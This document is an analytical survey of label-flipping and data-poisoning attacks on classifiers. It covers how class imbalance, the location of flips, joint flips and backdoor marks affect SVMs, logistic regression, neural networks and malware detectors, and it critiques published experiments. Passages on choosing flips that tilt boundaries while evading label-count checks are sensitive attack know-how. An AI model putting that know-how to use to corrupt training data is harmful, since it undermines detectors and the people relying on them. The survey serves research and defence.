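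Diochnos makes a related point about choosing among candidate rules by counting their errors on the training set. A rule with true error R has an expected error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R against the noisy labels, so the better of two rules still has the lower expected error count. Wrong labels placed at random therefore do mild damage, which makes them a useful comparison for wrong labels in chosen places.

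LDA does not share this robustness unless the classes are equally common. Cannings and colleagues simulated two Gaussian classes in the plane, the common one centred at −1 on the first axis and the rare one at 1, with nine common examples to each rare one. They then flipped 30 per cent of all labels. The rare class's zone shrinks even though the flips raise its share of the labels from 10 to 34 per cent. According to the formula they derive for large datasets, the boundary moves from 1.10 to 2.02, farther from the common class. After the flips, about 79 per cent of the examples labelled rare belong to the common class, so the averages of the two labelled groups nearly coincide, and LDA relies more on how frequent each label is. By the same formula, the rare class's recall drops from 46 to about 16 per cent. The overall error rises only from 7.0 to 8.6 per cent.

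Flipping equal numbers from each class keeps the class counts fixed, but on uneven data it mislabels a larger share of the rare class. With 900 common and 100 rare examples, flipping 30 of each leaves the counts unchanged but mislabels 30 per cent of the rare class and 3.3 per cent of the common class. Rare labels then form a local majority only where the true probability of the rare class exceeds 0.70, rather than 0.50. In the example above, this moves the ideal boundary for the noisy labels from 1.10 to about 1.52. The cleanest starting point is therefore a training set with equal classes, where flipping equal numbers also means flipping at equal rates.

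### Rare classes

The same arithmetic explains why a fixed number of flips does more damage in a rare class. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested an extreme case with MELAUDIS, a collection of about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. About 8,100 are of cars, about 600 are of trams, and between 220 and 260 are of each of the other types: trucks, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Dahme converted the recordings to spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time, and trained a small convolutional network on them. To poison the training set, Dahme relabelled randomly chosen truck recordings as cars. The poisoned results are averages over three runs.

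| Truck labels flipped | Share of the dataset | Trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 1% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 2% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

Forty-eight labels are half a per cent of the dataset but about 26 per cent of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. Flipping 48 car labels would have affected less than 1 per cent of that class.

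Overall accuracy reveals little here. A network that labelled every vehicle a car would score about 84 per cent. Trucks make up 2.7 per cent of the data, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points. That limit covers only errors on trucks, though Dahme applies it to any attack on the class. An attack that also made the network confuse buses with cars could lower accuracy further.

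It is puzzling, though, that accuracy stayed the same to one decimal place with 48 flips. If the clean network recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about two and a half points. Perhaps the clean network recognised few trucks to begin with and mistook the others for buses or trams, or perhaps other classes improved by chance. Dahme reports how often trucks were classified as cars but not the recall of each class, so the results don't show what happened. The row with 192 flips is also puzzling, since it requires more trucks than the training set contained.

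The size of the collapse is surprising too. After 48 random flips, about 74 per cent of the training trucks still have the right label, so a classifier that followed the local majority would still recognise trucks if they sounded quite unlike cars. The collapse suggests either that the two classes overlap heavily or that something in the training made the network unusually sensitive to the flips. An easy follow-up test would be to delete the 48 trucks instead of relabelling them, which would show how much of the harm came from having fewer correct examples and how much from the wrong labels. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks, in which each truck would account for 2.6 percentage points.

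Class size also appears to matter in backdoor attacks, where the attacker stamps a small mark on some training images and gives them a wrong label, so that the mark later triggers that label. *RPP* (2026) applied such an attack to datasets with one majority class and nine minority classes, relabelling marked images from the minority classes as the majority class. With the same number of altered images, the attack succeeded more often as the ratio between the largest and smallest class grew. Imbalanced datasets were also more vulnerable than balanced ones at a fixed share of altered images. The mark distinguishes this attack from a plain label flip, but the difference may not matter much in very small classes. When Dahme added a mark to the 48 relabelled trucks, the network classified 94.9 per cent of test trucks as cars, whether or not they had the mark.

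Overall accuracy can also make a remedy look better than it is. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compared training methods designed for wrong labels on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, and on a version with very uneven class sizes. On the original set, every method beat ordinary training in every class. On the uneven version, two of them beat ordinary training in overall accuracy but did worse on the minority classes. Methods of this kind discard examples that the network fits poorly early in training, assuming their labels are wrong, but the network often fits correctly labelled examples from rare classes poorly at that stage too.

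### How published tests handle balance

When classes are nearly equal in size, the choice of performance measure hardly matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped labels in MNIST, whose ten digit classes are of similar size. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 7.2 points of macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight. Uneven classes need more care, and two recent malware studies handle them differently.

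Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families. The largest family, Winwebsec, has 4,360 samples and the smallest, Harebot, has 53. They flipped the same percentage of training labels at random within every family, from 10 per cent upwards in steps of 10. Each family therefore loses the same share of its correct labels, but the families do not receive mislabelled samples evenly. Ten per cent of Winwebsec is 436 labels, more than the four smallest families contain combined.

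If each flipped label goes to one of the other six families at random, then at a flip rate of 10 per cent Harebot keeps about 48 correct examples and gains about 133 wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of the programs labelled Harebot then belong to other families, compared with only about 1.5 per cent of those labelled Winwebsec, although the nominal flip rate is the same for both.

Bhargava and Stamp report accuracy, precision and recall for each model as a whole, not for each family. The accuracy of their SVM barely changed until they had flipped more than 60 per cent of the labels, and they conclude that it is remarkably robust. That is plausible for the large families, because when 60 per cent of a family's labels are spread over six other families, each wrong label is attached to only about 10 per cent of its examples, while the right label is still attached to 40 per cent. But the four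 small families together make up 3.1 per cent of the data, so a model could misclassify every example from them and its accuracy would fall by only about three points.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, tested what happens when disguised malware enters a training set. They modified malicious programs so that a detector classified them as harmless, then added some of these files to the training data of a new detector, which combines many small decision trees. They varied the share of the added files that were wrongly labelled "benign". To keep the classes balanced, they removed existing examples "with opposite labels".

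As a control, the study varies the labels on the added files from all correct to all wrong while keeping the amount and kind of added data the same. On the dataset sorted by malware family, the detector trained without any added files classified 26.1 per cent of disguised test files as harmless. Adding wrongly labelled files equal to 0.5 per cent of the training data raised this share to 92.8 per cent, while adding correctly labelled files generally lowered it. The harm therefore came from the wrong labels and not from the odd-looking files themselves. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on ordinary test files, was 0.9960 before and after the poisoning.

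The description of the removal step is unclear. To keep the counts level after adding a file labelled benign, one removes another file labelled benign, not one with the opposite label. Depending on what the description means, the procedure may have kept the classes even in some runs and made them less even in others. At 0.5 per cent, this could change the class proportions by only about one percentage point, far too little to explain a jump from 26 to 93 per cent. At 20 per cent, the highest level Košťál and Jureček tested, it could matter a good deal. They also trained only one classifier for each combination of settings, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

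Third, changing the class balance can alter the boundary region itself. Removing examples to even out the classes also changes which examples are neighbours, and altering examples near the boundary can change the class proportions. In *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues*, Dapaah, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) set out a plan for separating class imbalance from class overlap, the mixing of classes in the same part of the input space. They therefore plan to measure both again after every change to the training set. To measure overlap, they will link all training examples into a tree of the shortest possible total length and calculate the share of examples linked directly to the other class. They have not published results yet.

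### A controlled test

These studies suggest a way to separate the effects. An experimenter can start with equal classes, say 100 examples of each, and use the clean model to identify a fragile region before any poisoning. They can then train a model on each of four versions of the data.

| Training set | Added examples | Labels, − to + |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | none | 100 to 100 |
| Correct additions | 10 from each class in the fragile region, correctly labelled | 110 to 110 |
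| Random wrong labels | 10 from each class at random places, wrongly labelled | 110 to 110 |
| Fragile wrong labels | 10 from each class in the fragile region, wrongly labelled | 110 to 110 |

The correct additions should use the same inputs as the fragile wrong labels. Any difference between the models trained on these two sets then comes from the labels, since the inputs, training set size and class counts all match. The difference between the model trained with the correct additions and the clean baseline is the effect of extra data in the region, which could well be an improvement.

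Comparing wrong labels at fragile places with wrong labels at random places tests whether location matters, the subject of the next section. The comparison is slightly flawed because the extra *inputs* are also in different places. A fifth training set, with correctly labelled points added at the random places, lets one subtract the effect of the inputs at each location and compare the effects of the wrong labels alone.

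The design is simpler for label flips because they don't change the inputs. The clean baseline already serves as the correctly labelled version, so the only other conditions needed are the random and fragile flips.

The experimenter should choose the fragile examples separately within each class, because a single list of the examples nearest the boundary could consist mostly of one class and reintroduce the imbalance the test was supposed to remove. Dapaah and colleagues plan to take the quarter of each class that lies closest to an example of the other class. They also keep the test set fixed and change only the training data, so differences in results can't come from different test examples.

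Three measurements cover most of the possible effects. The first is the share of inputs that the poisoned model classifies differently from the clean model, which detects boundary shifts that leave accuracy unchanged. Two neural networks trained on clean data also disagree on some inputs, which is called churn, so for networks the useful figure is how much more often a poisoned network disagrees with a clean one than two clean ones disagree with each other. This figure is worth computing separately for inputs inside and outside the fragile region.

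Recall per class shows which classes the errors fall on, and balanced accuracy gives a single figure that a large class can't dominate. For two classes, *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data* (2026) defines the corresponding balanced error as the average of the two classes' error rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes that this equals the ordinary error on a population where both classes are equally common. Balanced accuracy should accompany the recalls, not replace them, because a gain in one class can hide a loss in the other, as the Gaussian example showed.

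Balanced error has another advantage when the *test* labels contain mistakes. Suppose that 90 per cent of the test messages labelled spam really are spam, and that 5 per cent of those labelled legitimate are spam too. A formula in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* then gives

measured balanced error = 0.85 × true balanced error + 0.075

so a filter with a true balanced error of 10 per cent appears to have one of 16 per cent. The measured figure is wrong, but the better of two filters still comes out ahead. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) describes a stronger result by Menon and colleagues: among measures built from the two classes' error rates, only balanced error keeps the same best classifier whatever the noise rates and class proportions. This assumes that chance picks the mislabelled examples within each class. Annotators may well make more mistakes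 near the boundary, and for tests of fragile regions a carefully checked test set is the safer choice.

Each comparison also needs many random seeds, and each seed should redraw both the wrong labels and the network's starting weights. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three runs, but less than half a standard deviation with twenty. However, more seeds do not make up for a small test class. If recall is measured on only 39 trucks, retraining more networks will not show how well the classifier does on trucks in general.

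A test that uses equal numbers of wrong labels from both classes can find little effect where a one-sided attack would do serious harm. Ten wrong − labels at 0.5 and ten wrong + labels at −0.5 pull a linear boundary in opposite directions, and in the Gaussian example LDA would leave it exactly at 0. To study a one-sided attack, the experimenter can inject 20 wrong − labels and train the model twice, first on the unweighted data and then with each − example weighted by 100/120, so that both classes count equally in the loss. The difference between the two models estimates how much of the effect comes from class frequency.

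Real attackers don't need to preserve class balance. Someone who reports a competitor's newsletters as spam adds only spam labels, and the resulting shift in class frequency is part of the attack. The exception is an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a sudden change in the number of labels per class is one of the easiest things for a defender to check.

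## Do wrong labels near the boundary do the most harm?

There are good reasons to expect wrong labels near the boundary to do the most harm. An input close to the boundary changes class after only a small shift, and in cleanly separated data, the examples closest to a linear SVM's boundary determine its position.

The most direct test would inject a few wrong labels into a low-margin region and the same number elsewhere, while keeping the classes balanced, as in the controlled design of the previous section. No one seems to have published this exact test. A handful of experiments flip labels near the boundary, far from it or at random, but they usually flip many labels and do not control class balance.

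The six training points from earlier suggest that the answer depends on the classifier. Class − is at −3, −2 and −1, and class + is at 1, 2 and 3. The boundary starts at 0, and the table shows where it moves after one + label flips.

| Rule | Flip the + at 1 (nearest) | Flip the + at 3 (farthest) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 1.5 | 0, but everything above 2.5 becomes − |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 3 | 1 | 0, no change |
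| Logistic regression, λ = 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

In a three-nearest-neighbour classifier, only the wrong label near the boundary does harm, but in logistic regression, the wrong label far from the boundary moves it about 60 per cent farther than the near one does.

### Nearest, farthest and random flips

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) made an early and still unusually complete comparison in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. They trained SVMs on poisoned data and compared seven ways of choosing which labels to flip, always flipping the same number. Three of these methods simply flip the labels nearest to the boundary, those farthest from it, or a random set. For the random method, they drew ten sets and counted only the most harmful one, so it is a tougher benchmark than accidental mislabelling would be.

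The other four rules optimise the choice, for an attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm. They differ in what they try to maximise:

- the retrained SVM's errors on the training examples, judged by the original labels (Xiao and colleagues call this rule "correlated clusters")
- the retrained SVM's penalised hinge loss, again on the original labels
- the angle between the clean boundary and the poisoned one
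- the gap between how badly the clean SVM fits the poisoned labels and how well the retrained one does

The synthetic tests used points in a plane, with the classes separated by a straight line in one dataset and by a parabola in the other. Each SVM was trained on 200 points, 20 of them with flipped labels, and tested on 800. The optimised choices generally caused more errors than the simple rules. On the parabolic data, with a radial kernel, correlated clusters raised the test error from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent, which is 154 more mistakes.

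That result counts against an earlier recommendation, from theoretical work, to use kernels with bounded values, such as the radial one, because they limit how much a single example can add to the score. The limit helps against an attacker who can move inputs to extreme positions. Here only the labels change, and Xiao and colleagues point out that well-chosen flips may bend a curved boundary more easily than a straight one.

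Xiao and colleagues then took 500 training and 500 test examples from each of five public datasets. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, choosing the flips by optimisation brought the error close to 50 per cent, while flipping the labels nearest the boundary, farthest from it or at random hardly brought it to 30 per cent. Farthest-first did rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against those with a radial kernel. The researchers don't single out nearest-first as strong with either kernel.

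All the rules could flip the same number of labels, but the paper does not discuss class balance. This matters most for the two distance rules. If one class spreads out farther from the boundary than the other, farthest-first will flip mostly that class's labels. If all 100 flips hit that class, 250 labels of each kind would become 150 and 350, and some of the damage would come from the change in class frequency rather than from distance.

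### Two later tests

In *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021), Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues expected wrong labels near the boundary to do the most harm. They trained a linear SVM on Bot-IoT, a collection of simulated network traffic, and flipped between 5 and 50 per cent of the labels, either at random or starting with the points closest to the boundary, which have the smallest margins. With half the labels flipped, accuracy was 44.1 per cent for random flips and 61.0 per cent for small-margin flips, while recall was 61.3 and 91.3 per cent. They rejected their hypothesis and concluded that an attacker has to flip labels with large margins. The claim about large margins rests on work by Xiao and colleagues, because they did not deliberately flip large-margin labels in their own experiment.

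The first part is also doubtful. When half of all labels flip at random, the labels no longer carry any information about the two classes, so this comparison has little to do with a few wrong labels. The flips also change the class balance. Only 477 of the 3.67 million records are normal traffic, so nearly every flip relabels an attack as normal, and the labelled ratio of attacks to normal traffic falls from almost 8,000 to 1 to about even.

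There is also something wrong with the scores. Precision is the share of predicted attacks that really are attacks, and there is so little normal traffic that even random guessing would give a precision above 99.9 per cent. The study reports 61 and 62 per cent. It may have compared the predictions with the flipped labels instead of the true ones, in which case the scores do not measure harm to the detector.

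Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, instead flipped only the labels of the points farthest from the boundary. They poisoned 5 to 25 per cent of each of three datasets and tested six algorithms. The datasets were Iris (a small set of flower measurements with three classes), MNIST (handwritten digits) and ISIC (603 skin images in four classes).

| Algorithm | Reported effect of flipping the farthest labels |
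|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes (one bell curve per feature and class) | Iris: accuracy from 93.0 to 56.1% with 25% flipped; smaller effects on MNIST and ISIC |
| Nearest neighbour | Iris: down 40.4 points with 25% flipped; ISIC: down to 63% |
| Decision tree | With 25% flipped, down 31.6 points on Iris, 15.2 on MNIST and 17.9 on ISIC |
| Random forest (a vote among trees) | With 25% flipped, 82.4% on MNIST; ISIC from 87 to 61.3% |
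| SVM | Little effect |
| Small neural network | Little effect, except for a failure on Iris with 15% flipped |

Paracha and colleagues describe trees and forests as the most resilient, mainly because of their results on Iris. With 15 per cent of the Iris labels flipped, trees lost 12 points and forests 18, while nearest neighbour lost 23 and naive Bayes 56. But naive Bayes lost only 37 points with 25 per cent flipped, a sign that the Iris results are unsteady.

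The nearest-neighbour figures are also inconsistent. In a separate table that varies k, the largest loss on Iris is 16 points, not 40. The accuracies in that table are nearly all multiples of 1/38, while those in the text are multiples of 1/57, so they probably come from different test sets. On either set, one misclassified flower lowers accuracy by around two points.

The study did not flip labels near the boundary or at random for comparison, so it can't show that flipping the farthest ones does more harm. The flips also changed the class balance. With 15 per cent of the ISIC labels flipped, the largest class's share fell from 76 to 64 per cent. "Farthest" means something different for each algorithm. For nearest neighbour, Paracha and colleagues used an example's distance to its own neighbours, which measures isolation more than distance from the boundary.

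### Why far labels can win

A wrong label's pull depends on the loss function and on whether the attacker injects a new example or flips an existing label. Flipping a label also removes a correct pull. The table gives the total change in pull, before multiplying by the input x.

| | Near the boundary | Deep inside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, injection | 0.5 | nearly 1 |
| Logistic loss, flip | 1 | 1 |
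| Hinge loss, injection | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge loss, flip | 2 | 1 |

The expectation that wrong labels near the boundary do the most harm has some support for label flips in an SVM. Flipping a clean example with a margin below 1 removes its help in holding the boundary in place, whereas a clean example deep in its zone has no weight to remove. In logistic regression, flips near the boundary don't have this added effect.

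The factor x can easily outweigh a difference of two to one. In a linear model, each flip pushes the weights in the direction −yx. The component of that push along the current weights w is proportional to −y(w·x), the negative of the example's margin. Flipping the examples farthest from the boundary therefore does the most to shrink the weights, and flipping enough of them can reverse the weights' direction.

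Shrinking the weights doesn't move the boundary or change any predictions by itself, but it makes the boundary easier to shift. In the logistic example above, flipping the + at 1 leaves a slope of 0.76 and an offset of −0.46, while flipping the + at 3 leaves a slope of 0.40 and an offset of −0.39. The far flip changes the offset less, but the boundary ends up farther out because the slope has fallen so much.

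This advantage disappears with a radial kernel, because each example mostly affects the classifier's output near itself. That fits the poor performance of farthest-first against Xiao and colleagues' radial SVMs.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies logistic regression trained across several machines, which compute gradients on their own data for a server to average. The paper derives a rule for choosing which labels to flip and proves that it is the attacker's best choice at each training step, though not necessarily over the whole run. On image datasets, flips chosen this way reduced accuracy much more than the same number of random flips.

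The paper also splits the budget into the share of the data that the attacker can change and the share of labels flipped within it. For the same total number of flips, wider access can do more damage than heavier flipping. For example, an attacker could flip 5 per cent of all labels by flipping 10 per cent of those in half the dataset or every label in a twentieth of it, but only the first option lets the attacker pick the most useful labels to flip.

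### Flips that work together

Nearest-first and farthest-first both rank labels individually, but the effect of one flip depends on the other flips. The next table uses a plane with a vertical boundary, with class + on the right and class − on the left. Every example in the table lies one unit from the boundary.

| Labels flipped | Push on the weights (x₁, x₂) | Push on the offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
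| + at (1, 5) and + at (1, −5) | (−2, 0) | −2 | The boundary slides to the right |
| + at (1, 5) and − at (−1, −5) | (−2, −10) | 0 | The boundary tilts |

These pairs can't be distinguished by ranking points by distance. The tilting pair also leaves the class counts unchanged, so a defender who only counts labels wouldn't notice it. Xiao and colleagues use the same idea in the rule that maximises the angle between the boundaries. The rule favours well-classified examples with + labels on one side of a random line and − labels on the other, so that together they rotate the boundary.

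Nearest-first has the opposite problem. It tends to pick labels from both sides of the boundary, and these pull in opposite directions. Suppose we flip two of the six labels on the line, one from each class, and retrain the logistic model:

- If the flipped labels are the nearest pair, at −1 and 1, the boundary stays at exactly 0 and no prediction changes.
- If they are the farthest pair, at −3 and 3, the slope falls to exactly zero. Every input now gets a score of 0, and the classifier can't tell the classes apart at all.

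Both cases flip two labels and keep the classes equal in size, so they differ only in where the flips are. The dataset is very small, though, and two flips mislabel a third of its six points.

Wrong labels can also act jointly with nearest neighbours. With k = 3, flipping the + at 3 changes nothing, and flipping the + at 2 moves the boundary to 1. Flipping both puts the entire line in the − zone, because the two wrong labels outvote the remaining +. This may be why more neighbours did not always help in Paracha and colleagues' test. On MNIST with 25 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was 85.3 per cent with k = 3, 76.1 per cent with k = 5 and 87.5 per cent with k = 15. If many of the flipped digits lie close together, raising k moderately can add more wrong labels than right ones to the vote.

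An attacker can account for the joint effects of label flips by updating the influence estimates after each one. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) did this with Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, training only the top layer of a pre-trained image network. It flipped the label with the most influence on one test image, recomputed the influences, and repeated. It also tried reversing each attack, in case the opposite set of flips worked with fewer labels.

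### Neural networks

There is less evidence on how the placement of wrong labels affects neural networks, but random flips provide a clear baseline. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018), a network trained on MNIST with 80 per cent of its labels replaced by other random digits still classified 93.9 per cent of test images correctly. A loss function that rewards large margins raised this to 96.4 per cent.

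As with the large malware families in the previous section, the correct label is still the most common one. About 20 per cent of the 7s are labelled 7, and only about 9 per cent are labelled as each of the other digits. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) shows that for uniform noise the best possible classifier stays correct until the share of wrong labels exceeds (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. For ten digits that is 90 per cent. If mislabelled 7s all become 1s, the limit can be as low as 50 per cent. If the noise is concentrated where the boundary can move, accuracy can drop even when few labels are wrong overall. Methods designed to cope with wrong labels also lost accuracy when the noise depended on the input.

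Oyen's result is the best support for the natural expectation that wrong labels near the boundary do the most harm, but *BadLabel* (2023) comes to nearly the opposite view. The paper compares kinds of label noise in a drawn example with three classes. According to the paper, wrong labels near the boundary may shift it but do not ruin learning completely. The BadLabel method tends to flip clusters of labels far from the boundary, which can lead a network to learn a complicated wrong boundary or make training unstable. However, the example changes distance and clustering together. A cluster of wrong labels can outweigh the correct ones around it wherever it lies, so the damage may come more from the clustering than from the distance.

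A point's distance to the boundary also changes during training. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) measured how far each training image is from the closest image with a different label, which limits how large its margin can be. On MNIST, wrong labels reduced this limit for many images, including correctly labelled ones. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. For example, a mislabelled 7 in the middle of a tight group of 7s becomes the closest image with a different label for many of them. If an attacker flips a label far from the old boundary, a network that fits the wrong label has to put a new boundary close to that point.

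Flipped labels near a class boundary are harder to notice. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) estimates the amount of noise in a dataset without knowing the true labels. In its experiments, mistakes placed near class boundaries each raised the estimate by less on average. This result measures how visible the mistakes are, not how much they reduce accuracy.

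### Changed predictions or added errors?

Part of the disagreement is over what "harm" means. Suppose a classifier gives each region the most common label among the training examples there, and each region has 100 examples. A region near the boundary might have 60 examples labelled + and 40 labelled −, while one deep in the + zone might have 95 labelled + and 5 labelled −.

Reversing the majority takes 11 flips in the mixed region and 46 in the pure one. An attacker with a budget of 46 can therefore reverse four mixed regions or one pure region. With 100 new inputs per region, the results are:

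| Where the flips go | Flips used | Predictions changed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mixed regions | 44 | 400 | 80 |
| One pure region | 46 | 100 | 90 |

A flip near the boundary changes about four times as many predictions as one farther away, but it adds almost the same number of errors because many of the changed predictions were wrong before and are now right. In general, reversing the prediction in a region takes flips equal to half the difference between the two classes' counts there and adds errors equal to the whole difference, so each flip adds about two errors wherever it is. This assumes as many new inputs as training examples and ignores the extra flip needed to break a tie. Xiao and colleagues cite a theoretical limit with the same factor, under which an adversary who corrupts a share η of the labels can force a test error of at least 2η. Their best attack on the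 parabolic data flipped 10 per cent of the labels and added 19 percentage points of error, close to the 20 that two errors per flip would give, although a radial SVM follows local majorities only roughly.

To do harm, the flips also have to go in one direction. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) considers annotators who choose each label at random according to the true odds. In a 60-to-40 region, they choose + 60 per cent of the time. Their labels differ from the true ones in 48 per cent of cases, but the mix of labels is still 60 to 40. In the paper's example, 24 per cent of all labels were wrong and most of the errors lay close to the boundary, but a classifier trained on them has the same expected error as one trained on the true labels. An attacker who changes only + labels to − can reverse the majority in a 60-to-40 region by changing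 11 per cent of the region's labels.

If the aim is to change the classification of one chosen input t, the influence formula from earlier gives yet another ranking. Flipping the example (x, y) changes the score of t by roughly −y·tᵀH⁻¹x, so the effect depends on how closely x lines up with t after the adjustment by H. The flipped example's margin still doesn't matter, but the target's does, because a score close to zero needs only a small change to switch sign.

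Wrong labels near the boundary therefore do the most harm only in some cases. Inputs near the boundary are usually the easiest to reclassify. If the classifier relies on nearby training points, reclassifying these inputs takes the fewest wrong labels when the labels are placed among them, in areas where the correct class has only a slight majority, and all favour the same wrong class. In a linear model, the most effective wrong labels may be far from the boundary. Wrong labels near the boundary do not, in general, raise overall error more than those elsewhere.

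## How few wrong labels are enough?

An attacker may need only one wrong label to change the class of one chosen input, as with the islands in nearest-neighbour classifiers. Raising the overall error usually takes more, because the wrong labels have to outweigh correct ones in many places. A low number for one of these goals is therefore little evidence of a low number for the other.

### Changing one prediction

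*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only flip training labels. The attacker knows that the victim uses a linear classifier, but not which loss function or training procedure. The paper defines robustness for a given test input and the class the attacker wants it to receive. It is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test input that class.

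Robustness is the smallest number of training labels that a linear classifier can get wrong while giving the test input the attacker's desired class. If the attacker flips exactly those labels, that classifier fits the whole training set.

In the six-point example, suppose the attacker wants the input 2.7 to be classified as −. A cut at 2.8 does this but misclassifies the two points at 1 and 2, which are labelled +. No linear rule does it with fewer mistakes, so the robustness is 2.

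In more dimensions, the search becomes an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the weights w, the offset b, and a switch δᵢ for each training example, which is 1 if its label flips and 0 if not. The program minimises Σδᵢ subject to

- yₜ(w·xₜ + b) ≥ ε
- yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Mδᵢ ≥ ε for every training example i
- yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − M(1 − δᵢ) ≤ −ε for every training example i

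Here xₜ is the test input, yₜ is the desired class, ε is a tiny positive number and M is a large one (1,000 in the experiments). The top condition requires the classifier to assign the desired class to the test input. When δᵢ is 0, the middle condition forces example i to have a positive margin, and M makes the bottom condition easy to satisfy. When δᵢ is 1, the bottom condition forces the example to have a negative margin, and M makes the middle condition easy to satisfy.

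Gupta and colleagues argue that deciding whether the robustness is below a given number is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is easy because it only requires counting a classifier's mistakes. To show that finding the answer is hard, they translate the vertex cover problem, which is known to be hard, into a poisoning problem. The task in vertex cover is to pick the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one end among them. Each point becomes a training example with label −. Each link becomes an example with label +, whose features are those of its two ends plus one extra feature. The test input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as −. That pushes the extra feature's weight down, so a link example can stay + only if one of its ends flips to +. The smallest number of flips needed therefore equals the size of the smallest cover, which is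 two for a triangle.

The published proof has a gap because it ignores the offset b. A rule that labels any example with at least two features present as + fits every label in the construction and already labels the test input −, so no flips are needed. The proof holds for linear rules without an offset. The conclusion also holds for rules with an offset once the construction includes many copies of a + example whose features are all zero, which stop b from being negative.

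Exact answers take too long to compute on large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training set into groups, solve the integer program for each group and add up the results. The best classifier for the whole set is also a candidate in every group, so no group's minimum can exceed the number of mistakes that classifier makes there. But if a group has fewer examples than features, a linear rule can usually fit it whatever the labels are, and a group that can be fitted this way adds nothing to the bound.

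To find an upper bound on the number of label flips needed, the method trains a linear classifier on the original training set plus copies of the test input with the desired label. There are more copies than original examples. If the classifier gives the test input the desired class, flipping the original training labels it gets wrong is enough to change the test input's class. The method repeats this ten times and uses the smallest number of flips as the bound.

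### What some classifier could do and what training does

In one case, with a training set of 1,404 handwritten digits, changing the labels of two examples from 0 to 4 caused a linear classifier to misclassify a particular 0 as a 4. For some other digits, changing one label was enough.

The table shows averages over all test inputs for six of the fifteen datasets. For the last column, Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels behind each upper bound, retrained, and checked whether the new classifier gave the test input the desired class.

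| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as a share | Desired class after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing images, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, word counts | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |
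| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111.2 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The average upper bound ranges from about 1 per cent of the training labels for the digits to nearly 32 per cent for the loans. The paper's introduction gives the lowest average as 3 per cent, which matches the letters and the census data but not the digits. The lower bound averages less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets, so the true value often lies between almost zero and several hundred labels.

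The datasets with the smallest upper bounds are also the ones where retraining most often fails to give the attacker's result. For the digits, retraining gives that result 17 per cent of the time. The claim that some linear classifier could read a particular 0 as a 4 is much weaker than the claim that the trained classifier will do so.

The six points show why. After the labels at 1 and 2 are flipped, any cut between 2 and 3 fits all the labels, including one at 2.8. A hard-margin SVM puts its boundary at 2.5, and logistic regression with λ = 1.3 puts it at about 1.85, so both still classify 2.7 as +. If the attacker flips the labels at 2 and 3 instead, the logistic regression boundary moves to about 5.5 and the attack succeeds. That pair doesn't count under Gupta and colleagues' definition, because no single cut fits the resulting labels.

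The robustness can also overstate how many wrong labels are needed, because real training allows some errors. If only the + at 2 is flipped, a cut at 0 and a cut at 2.8 each get one label wrong. A learner that simply minimises training errors might choose either, so a single flip could be enough even though the robustness is 2. The lower bound therefore doesn't guarantee safety for a classifier that does not fit every training label.

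If a dataset is so noisy that no linear rule fits the original labels, the count includes the mistakes that even the best rule makes before any attack. That probably explains why the upper bound for the film reviews averages 1,758 with a standard deviation of just 24 across 872 test sentences. A measure of each sentence's security would surely vary more. An earlier method by Yang, Xu and Yu, which requires knowledge of the victim's model and uses influence to choose the flips, needed an average of only 67 flips on the same data and succeeded 61 per cent of the time. So the high percentages at the bottom of the table do not show that an attacker needs to corrupt a quarter of the labels.

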